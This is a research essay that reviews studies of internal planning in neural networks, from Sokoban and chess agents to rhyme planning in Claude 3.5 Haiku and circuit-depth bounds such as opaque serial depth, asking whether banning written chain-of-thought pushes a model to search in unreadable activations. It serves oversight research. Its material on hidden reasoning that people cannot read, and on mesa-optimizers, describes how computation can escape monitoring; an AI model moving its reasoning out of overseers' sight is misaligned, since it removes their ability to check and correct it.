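In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of the same design and repeated the test. They showed it the opening position several times without carrying out its moves. Six of these extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The extra computation prevented this greedy mistake, as one would expect if the network was still working on a plan.

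The network could also get more time by itself. Early in a level, it would often walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured this behaviour because it gave the network more rounds of computation. When they forced six extra rounds at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the walking with waiting.

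These circles are the closest match in the game studies to the objection about the ban. Training produced an indirect way to get more computation, despite a drawback. But this works only because the network carries its activations from one step to the next. A predictor that starts afresh with every question and answers in one pass can't get more computation by delaying its answer.

The researchers read the plan with a probe that predicted which way a box would leave each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They then edited the activations to make the probe read a different direction. The box went the new way in 49% of attempts, and in 82% of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level.

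Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, requiring that a network form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board alone, and showed the plans changing. In one level, the network first represented a short but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. By changing these plans directly, Bush and colleagues could steer the network's actions. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

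The two groups disagreed about whether this was search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign in 2024 that the network held several plans at once and chose the most valuable, although they had low confidence in this negative result. A year later, several of the same researchers largely reversed it by studying the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that works roughly like this:

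1. The network marks possible first pushes next to each box and possible last pushes next to each target.
2. At each round of computation, it extends these partial paths by a few squares.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Where two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

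The researchers confirmed the last step using a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route quickly disappeared, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights through which the routes suppress each other. Erasing the stored values in the 59 groups of activations that hold paths lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 groups. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level once the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4. A rule memorised for small levels would be unlikely to work on one that large. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately.

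This counts as internal search, although the network compares paths crudely. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because the network scores each complete path by its length. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still consider the network a mesa-optimizer, though that label also depends on whether it has an objective of its own.

The search relies heavily on recurrence, because a path grows a little each time the same layers run. A full ban on chain-of-thought would rule out this recurrence, and the Sokoban results are a good reason for the ban to cover recurrence as well as text. They are much weaker evidence about a network that has to answer in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence on Sokoban and reported that it represents a plan that affects its actions, but most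 of their other findings did not carry over to it.

### Planning a rhyme

A ban on chain-of-thought matters more for language models than for game-playing networks, but planning is harder to study in language models because there is rarely a single correct next word. It is easier to study in rhyming verse, where the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier one. A model that chooses that word in advance can write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

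In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for possible rhyming words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In an example from TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the first line ends with "grab it", and the model has chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before it starts the second line.

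Lindsey and colleagues then changed the model's activations at the line break, suppressing the features for the planned word and adding those for another. The model ended the line differently. The same change elsewhere in the text had no effect. The model's later words therefore depended on a choice it had represented in its activations but not yet written down.

This meets the definition of a plan, though a short one, but it is weaker evidence of search. Words that rhyme with "grab it" could come up by association, and the model can choose one without working out several possible second lines and comparing them. The model also spreads the work over many forward passes, one for each token of the line, and the later passes can use the activations from the line break. A predictor that returns a single probability has no later passes in which to carry out such a plan.

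Ordinary next-word prediction already rewards a little looking ahead, because human text contains many words that depend on the words after them. In a forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The answer is "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model has to represent "astronomer" before it writes the article.

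The rhyme result doesn't extend to every language model. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the open Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 relied on that information. If they had used only probes, they would have found planning in all three families. Claims about hidden planning in language models therefore need evidence from interventions, and larger models don't necessarily plan more just because they contain more readable information about upcoming text.

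### Existence is not causation

The Sokoban network shows that training by small steps can produce a search procedure, and its mechanism suggests how. Extending a path by one square helps on an easy level, even if the network can't yet erase a blocked path or choose between two good ones. Training could have added those abilities later, since each would have brought a small benefit. Leela's look-ahead could have developed in a similar way, one tactical pattern at a time.

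None of the studies shows that a ban on written reasoning causes internal search, because none compares a network trained under a ban with a similar one trained without it. The chess and Sokoban networks had no way to write out their reasoning, and they learned to plan from games that strongly reward looking ahead. They show what training can produce when all the computation has to happen in one pass or one recurrent network, but not how much less internal search the same training would have produced if the network could also have written down its moves.

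If anything, the language model result is evidence against the idea that forbidding chain-of-thought causes internal planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes internally even though nobody had forbidden it to reason in writing, so a ban can't have caused that planning. A ban could still make such planning longer or more common, but the rhyme study doesn't show whether it does.

The games are also unusually favourable to search. Their rules are simple and fixed, their positions are all built from the same few elements, and looking a few moves ahead can settle the outcome. Forecasting whether a regulator will approve a reactor involves no short list of legal moves, and a network trained to do it may reduce its error more by learning broad knowledge of regulators than by simulating what they will do. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because researchers know what reasoning to look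 for there, and they acknowledge that chess may be unusually favourable to look-ahead.

To test the objection directly, researchers would train two copies of the same language model on the same questions, letting only one reason in writing. They would then make both answer in a single pass and apply the methods from the chess studies, using interventions as well as probes. If the objection is right, the copy trained without written reasoning should rely more on internal look-ahead.

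## What happens when training takes written steps away from a language model?

Language models can learn to do without written steps, but training usually has to help them with the intermediate results. A small model trained only on questions and answers does badly at multiplying four-digit numbers. The same model can multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps if it first learns to write them out and researchers then gradually remove them during training. These experiments test the claim that forbidding chain-of-thought pushes a model to search internally more directly than the chess studies do, because they change what the model may write while keeping the task the same. But multiplication doesn't require choosing between alternatives, and neither do most of the other tasks researchers have used.

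### Deleting the working a little at a time

Deng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it would write the partial products 48 and 360, then the answer, 408. They then deleted the working from the left, eight tokens per round of training, and trained the model to produce what remained. Once 48 is gone, for example, the model has to write 360 and 408 without 48 to read. By the end, it has to give the answer immediately. The working for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, so deleting it takes about 31 rounds.

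| Digits in each number | Trained on answers alone | Working gradually deleted | Working kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

In this section, training on answers alone represents a ban on chain-of-thought from the start, and gradually deleting the written steps represents a later ban. Without written steps, training penalized every wrong digit, which favored building a multiplication procedure in the activations, but the model almost never multiplied numbers of five or more digits correctly.

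Even the gradual method was fragile. When Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per round instead of 8, training on seven-digit numbers failed. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting conditions, and one of them never recovered after its accuracy collapsed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model kept an accuracy above 70% with part of the working deleted, but it failed when all of it was deleted.

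The gains were smaller on school word problems, where the steps vary from one question to the next. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual deletion and 68% with written steps. Gradual deletion raised the accuracy of another model, Phi-3, only from 28% to 31%, while it reached 74% with written steps.

### How a network multiplies without writing

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network that had learned by gradual deletion. They trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. Gradual deletion led to 100% accuracy, while training on answers alone led to about 1%. A 12-layer model trained on answers alone also reached only about 1%, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure.

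The network reads and writes each number backwards, starting with the units. Call the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, where a₀ and b₀ are the units. To find answer digit k, the network needs a running sum:

running sum k = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1.

The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, the calculation is:

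| Answer digit | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Bai and colleagues found that the network stores the products of digits at earlier tokens and fetches them when it needs them. Scaled down to this example, where the input is "2 1 × 4 3 =", the mechanism would work roughly like this:

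1. In the first layer, an attention head at the token "4" reads the digits 1 and 4. The activations there now hold the product 4.
2. In the same layer, a head at the token "3" reads 2 and 3, which stores 6. A head at the equals sign reads 1 and 3, which stores 3.
3. When the tens digit is due, heads in the second layer fetch the stored 4 and 6. Their sum is 10, so the network writes 0.
4. For the hundreds digit, the second layer fetches the stored 3. It also needs the carry, but the written 0 doesn't reveal it, since 0 and 10 end in the same digit. The network therefore fetches the 4 and the 6 again.

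An attention head stores a weighted sum of its representations of the two digits, which is enough to identify their product. The four-digit network stores these sums in places that include the digits of the second number, separator symbols and answer digits it has already written.

A probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this network's activations than from those of the network trained only on answers. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question, this affected the answer digits that depend on it. The answers-only network missed many of these connections. Because they changed the input rather than the stored products, their evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence from interventions on Leela.

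The network follows a fixed procedure, retrieving products from the same places whatever the numbers are, and never has to choose between candidate answers. It can also do more computation than a predictor that returns a single probability, because an eight-digit answer takes at least eight forward passes.

### Why answers alone weren't enough

The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one. It later learned the third-lowest but never the four in the middle, which depend on the most partial products. It got about 81% of digits right but almost no complete answers. The errors in the middle digits kept producing gradients, but small adjustments to the weights no longer reduced those errors.

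Bai and colleagues then added a training signal that required some of the second-layer heads to predict the running sum at each answer digit (8, 10 and 4 in the example above). The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. This network could therefore learn the task without them, though it needed some guidance about the intermediate results.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line rather than from multiplication itself. If the products of digits are laid out in a grid, each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. But that network applies a local rule repeatedly, and its designer chose the grid to suit the task. A language model forbidden to use chain-of-thought would still have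 to find its method from a line of text.

The training data also matter. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone, multiplied five-digit numbers with 90% accuracy after learning from a mixture of easier and harder problems. They also cite a study in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of short and long multiplications. Easier problems seem to provide some of the guidance that written steps would give. This supports the objection, because a general predictor's training data would probably include simple versions of many hard questions.

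### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Training can also replace written steps with vectors, lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. Only a full ban would forbid this. CODI, for example, trains one model in two modes. In teacher mode, the model writes out its steps. In student mode, it produces a fixed number of vectors instead, and training pushes its activations just before the answer to match those in teacher mode.

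In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on a chain of calculations. Each step multiplies the current result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the inputs are 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate result is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39 after dividing by 50.

On two-step problems like this one, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result, 22 in the example, from the vectors. Information from the last input reached the answer position more directly. They then corrupted an earlier input and restored the original activations at different points. This recovered every answer when done at the start of the vector stage, but none when done at the later vectors, so the model had apparently finished the useful computation early. On three-step problems, they could read both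 intermediate results.

In chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan tested chains of up to 31 steps, and giving the model more vectors didn't reliably produce a longer internal chain. A model can still do fairly well this way because some steps erase most of the information about earlier inputs, so it needs to know much less about them. With a divisor of 50, for instance, 22 × 10 and 27 × 10 both leave a remainder of 20. With a prime divisor such as 41, no step loses information this way, and CODI's accuracy collapsed.

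| Divisor | Written steps | Answers alone | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100% | 46% | 91% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% | 44% |
| 41 | 100% | 5% | 9% |

CODI follows a fixed procedure on short chains, and on long ones it takes a shortcut that works when the early steps hardly matter. Even this partial path seems to come from training on written steps. It remained when Liang and Pan stopped matching the student's activations to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the training on written steps.

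They also trained a three-layer network of the same size on answers alone. Its activations showed the full chain, with each intermediate result readable at the next input. So training on answers alone can lead a network to work step by step internally. But the pattern did not appear in a five-layer network. Liang and Pan also read these results from the activations without testing whether the answer depended on them. Their comparison is close to the one the objection requires, since it uses networks of the same size on the same task, but the task requires no search.

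### Joining two facts

Questions that combine two facts offer a simpler test. To name the city where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to work out that Russ is married to Hay and then recall where Hay was born. With ordinary questions, a model may be able to skip the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together, so Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

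In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about couples like Russ and Hay, with each fact in a separate training example. The models could then answer new questions that required combining two facts if they wrote out the steps. Without writing the steps, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included answers both with and without steps for 450 other couples. This training therefore didn't teach the models to combine the facts internally. Balesni and colleagues didn't try deleting the steps gradually, which might have had a different effect.

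The models sometimes succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught a model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model got about 20% of such questions right without writing out any steps. No document could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts internally. Its further training had included only the invented facts, with no examples of combining two facts.

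Balesni and colleagues suspected that a network represents "Hay" differently as the answer to one question and as the starting point for another. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence for a similar mismatch. Shi taught models changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked for the head of state of the person's country. The models could name the new country, but their middle layers still represented the old one. Shi then added a training term that made these layers represent the new country as they would if the model had read its name. Accuracy on these two-fact questions rose from 30% to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, though the training included none of them. Training on practice questions written by another language model had left accuracy at 27%. The model could already reason from one fact to the next, but ordinary training hadn't put the new fact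 where it could be used in that reasoning.

Work on small networks is consistent with this. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves for a simple case that learning two facts separately doesn't let a model combine them directly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that networks could combine such facts after researchers added training examples that map the item that links them, such as Hay, to itself.

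Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer networks from scratch. These networks could use Hay's birthplace in a new two-fact question only if some training question had already used it as a second step. Otherwise, the upper layers had learned only to pass on an answer that the lower layers had found. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same layers twice, the network succeeded on every type of question. This solution relies on recurrent depth, which a full ban would rule out.

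A language model can learn to answer multi-step questions without seeing written steps if it trains on enough questions and answers. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks with GPT-2's design from scratch on individual facts and on questions with direct answers. In their larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of two facts, but chains of three took about 200,000 and chains of four about 2 million. Most of this increase came from the number of possible combinations, since each link could be any of 20 relations, such as "teacher" or "instructor". When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two links, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of four. Starting with shorter chains also greatly reduced the data needed.

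Probes and interventions suggested that the four-fact network looked up one fact after another as the question passed through its layers. Training on answers alone produced this real internal procedure, which is the strongest support for the objection among these studies. But the question specifies which relations to follow and in what order, so the network never has to explore a chain and abandon it.

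Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, tested a task a little closer to search. They added irrelevant facts to the prompt alongside the relevant ones, so a three-layer network had to pick out the right chain. It guessed at random for much of its training, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. However, the network only had to find the facts that connect to the question, not compare where different chains lead.

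### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a task where the network has to compare outcomes. One possibility is a small map of one-way streets where two streets leave the start but only one leads to the goal. Both look equally promising, so the network has to look two or three junctions ahead to find the right one. Using a new map for each question would prevent memorization. The answer should be a single token, to leave no room for written reasoning.

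Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on these maps in four ways.

| Group | What the model may write in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing before the answer | Imitates a training ban from the start |
| Written steps | A full exploration of the map | Provides the comparison without a ban |
| Gradual deletion | A full exploration that researchers slowly remove | Imitates a ban introduced later |
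| Filler | The same number of meaningless tokens | Separates the effect of extra computation from the effect of the words |

The comparison needs the filler group because writing gives a model more computation as well as readable intermediate results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that many studies change the written text, the hidden activations and the amount of computation together, so they can't tell which caused an improvement. A model that writes does more computation per question, so the groups couldn't match in both number of questions and total computation. Researchers could run the comparison twice, keeping a different one of these equal each time. They should also train for a long time, because the abrupt improvement that Guo and colleagues saw would be easy to miss in a short run.

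Afterwards, the researchers would have every model answer in one forward pass and look for the activations that represent where each street leads. They could edit those activations so that the wrong street appears to reach the goal. A network that compares the two streets should switch to it, while one that relies on a rule of thumb probably wouldn't. Comparing models at equal accuracy would also help, since a network that solves more maps may show more of any useful mechanism.

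A smaller version could start from existing work. Yu and colleagues trained models both with written reasoning and with direct answers, but they compared the models' accuracy, not their internal search. The gradual-deletion group could start from Searchformer, which Deng and colleagues cite. Searchformer is a transformer trained to write out the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and then trained further on shorter records of the search. Researchers could continue the deletion until no record remained without inventing a new training method.

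The answers-only group should search more than the written-steps group if writing and internal search are substitutes, and less if they are complements. The multiplication results also make it plausible that the answers-only group learns shortcuts and the gradual-deletion group searches the most. In that case, banning written steps from the start would create less hidden search than banning them in a model already trained to reason in writing.

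## How much search can a fixed number of layers hold?

A fixed number of layers limits search much less than it limits long chains of dependent reasoning. Each layer needs the results of the one below, so a single forward pass has room for only so many dependent steps. But a network can examine many possibilities at once, and when it searches this way, it may run out of width (how many numbers each layer holds), or fail to learn the method, long before it runs out of layers. The layer limit therefore gives only weak support to a defender of the ban who accepts that training rewards hidden search but argues that very little of it will fit.

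### Transformers as shallow circuits

The limit comes from the theory of circuits, which are made of simple gates connected by wires. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs, such as three, are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal has to pass through, one after another, on the longest route through the circuit. Depth measures time, because if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, a circuit of depth 5 finishes in five steps, whether it has ten gates or ten million.

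Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that threshold circuits of constant depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. Longer inputs need more gates but no more depth, and the number of gates grows only polynomially (like n² or n³ for n tokens). The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. A forward pass is limited to this class because it processes all the tokens in parallel, which also makes transformers fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit.

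Several kinds of reasoning probably don't fit in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving linear equations, checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and a standard form of AI planning. That these problems lie outside TC⁰ is unproven and rests on conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe these conjectures, so relying on them is a minor weakness.

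The proof also assumes that the transformer's numerical precision, in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input length. That more than covers real models, which use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the same limit holds at precision far beyond anything practical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead fixed the number of bits and rounded after every addition. Such a transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no threshold gates. On long enough inputs, it can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

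The more serious weakness is that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. If the conjectures hold, then for any given transformer there are planning problems too large for it to solve exactly, but the theorem doesn't give their size. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might solve small ones easily. So a designer can't use the theorem to determine whether a predictor could work through a 20-step plan in its activations.

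### What a written token adds

The theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens before it answers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit is.

In their construction, the model writes the value of one gate per token. For example, if a circuit computes "x₂ and not x₁", where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model computes "not x₁" in the first pass and writes 1. In the next pass, it looks up that 1 and x₂, applies AND, and writes 1 again. Each pass computes only one gate, but writing down the result gives the next step the full stack of layers, as writing down 92 did in the pen problem.

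Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, most of the networks got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five answers, but they could solve the task when they wrote out the steps. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so the researchers trained a comparison group to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. This group did worse than the networks that wrote out their steps on all three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently sequential, so extra guidance during training doesn't account for the whole advantage.

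A few chain-of-thought tokens add little power in theory. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer remains in the same shallow class if the number of steps it writes grows only as the logarithm of the input length. This is because there are few possible short texts. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 texts, so a wide circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems.

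The construction works whether or not the tokens count as reasoning, so a long answer can also hold intermediate results. For example, a report might give the delay at each of six suppliers before it gives the total. Both the depth limit and the objection therefore apply in full only to a predictor that answers with a single token or a probability.

### Opaque serial depth

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't measure the depth of a particular network. Counting layers is too crude, because one layer of attention contains many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps that passes through no intermediate result a person can read.

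To calculate it, they treat everything the model does as one large circuit, with the output of each forward pass wired to the input of the next. Each gate may add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one number. They mark the points that people can read, such as tokens, and measure the longest path that runs from one marked point to another without passing through a third. Since different circuits can compute the same function f, the depth is that of the shallowest one:

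Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ].

The circuit's size must grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would count as a circuit, and a network that reasons at length could look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a very small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

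| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so four multiplications count as one step. Adding four products takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

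The same rule gives the depth of a transformer that has L layers, processes T tokens and represents each token with D numbers. Every layer contains sums over D numbers, and attention also sums over up to T tokens. The opaque serial depth is therefore on the order of L(log T + log D). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated exact figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at full length |
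|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, 52 layers attend only to a limited window of nearby tokens. The other 10 attend to the whole text and each sum over it twice, so each doubling of the text's length adds 20 sequential steps. Going from 1,000 tokens to the full 128,000 gives the network far more material, but it takes only seven doublings and so adds 140 steps, or about 1%.

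The depth of 11,662 counts steps of arithmetic, mostly multiplying, adding and rescaling, and a single layer accounts for almost 190 of them. Fetching a result from another token takes an attention operation, and each layer has only one. A network that followed a chain of facts one link at a time, from Russ to his spouse to the spouse's birthplace and so on, could therefore get through at most about 62 links.

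The figures are upper bounds for two reasons. First, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured one circuit that performs the computation, but a shallower one may exist, and checking every alternative would be infeasible. For instance, computing six products, adding them up and then adding a constant takes five steps, but including the constant in the main sum takes only four. Their automatic calculator misses savings of this kind, and it gives 14,856 for the 27B model instead of 11,662. Second, the architecture only limits what the network could do, and training may leave most of that capacity unused. A bound can therefore rule out hidden chains longer than it allows, but even a high bound is not evidence that the network has long chains.

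Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect the measure to planning through Markov decision processes, which describe a world as a set of states where an agent's action and chance together determine the next state. Planning means finding the actions with the best expected result. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, but under widely held conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't do it in general. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This is the most direct theoretical support for the ban, but like the TC⁰ result, it concerns large problems. A plan that covers only a few turns may still fit in one pass.

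### How a ban changes the depth

When a model reasons in writing, people can read every token it writes, so its longest opaque path, meaning the longest run of sequential computation they can't read, is one forward pass. The same is true of a model of the same design that answers immediately. By this measure, banning written steps gives a network no more room for hidden sequential reasoning. The ban removes the readable part of the computation, and it can change the hidden part only by changing how much of that room the network learns to use.

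That comparison assumes that people can read what the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect written reasoning to stay readable as long as learning from human text shapes it more than any other training does, but they warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could weaken this. If a model's text became a code people couldn't read, the opaque path would run through every token it wrote, and a ban would shorten that path from thousands of forward passes to one. Designers who expect written reasoning to become unreadable therefore have a much stronger argument for the ban.

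The measure also supports extending the ban to loops in the activations. If the 27B model fed 100 unreadable vectors back into itself before answering, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 1.2 million. If a model could save activations and reuse them in later queries, its number of layers and tokens would set no bound. The Scientist AI rule against carrying memory between queries excludes reusing saved activations, but only a full ban excludes loops within a single query.

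A network can also get much bigger without getting deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. It has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by the same calculator. Part of the gap is because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 has 48. But a designer who relied on depth alone would consider the much larger model safer, which is reasonable only if hidden search needs depth more than size.

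### Long chains in few layers

Some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps can be done in far fewer. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, each containing the number of another box, and the task is to start at one box and follow the numbers 1,000 times. Following them one at a time takes 1,000 lookups, and none can start before the previous one finishes.

A faster method finds where every box leads. In the first round, it looks up where each box's target points to find where two steps lead. In the next round, it follows one two-step result and then another from where the first ends, to find where four steps lead.

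| Box | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | E | B | D |
| B | A | C | D | E |
| C | E | D | A | B |
| D | B | A | E | C |
| E | D | B | C | A |

Two steps from A lead to E, and two steps from E lead to B, so four steps from A lead to B. Each round doubles the number of steps in this way, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps, and combining some of the intermediate results gives exactly 1,000. The method takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000, but with 1,000 boxes it does about 10,000 lookups, most of them for boxes that the path never visits. It therefore needs less depth but more width, and a transformer has a great deal of width.

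In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky show that transformers can use this method. In their task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it and repeats this k times. They prove that a moderately sized transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log k, and that this number is enough. The networks they trained showed the same depth threshold and learned a similar method. Extra layers work better than extra text on this task, because shallow transformers that write out their steps have to go one step at a time and can't do it efficiently.

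*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) applies doubling to deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another, a problem closer to search. For every pair of junctions, the network records whether a route of at most one street exists, then at most two, then four. To check for a route of at most eight streets from A to B, it looks for a junction C with routes of at most four streets from A to C and from C to B. The construction uses 18 layers to set up the problem and read off the answer, and two layers for each doubling.

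By this count, a 32-layer network has room for seven doublings, enough for any map with up to 128 junctions. An 80-layer network, the depth of some large language models, could handle 2.1 billion junctions, and Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at that depth practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n junctions. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 junctions and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, which is more than any computer could process.

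But width doesn't always help. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to track a series of shuffles of five objects and measured how many shuffles the networks could follow accurately. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers. In a six-layer network, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. By their fitted curve, 24 layers are enough for about 300 shuffles.

Doubling fails when two halves of the work can't be combined in advance. Under the usual conjectures, even networks whose depth grows logarithmically can't solve linear equations or work out the output of an arbitrary circuit, so the defender of the ban is right that hidden computation will fail on large enough instances of these problems.

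### A wide but shallow tree

Searching through moves in a game suits a transformer better than the number of possible move sequences suggests. If each player has 30 possible moves per turn, the next six turns can go 30⁶, or 729 million, ways, but the tree has only six levels. A machine with enough width could evaluate all the final positions at once and work backwards, choosing the best move at each level for the player whose turn it is. Finding the best of 30 values by comparing pairs in parallel takes five steps, so working back through six levels takes 30. The bound for the 27B Gemma model is nearly 400 times as large.

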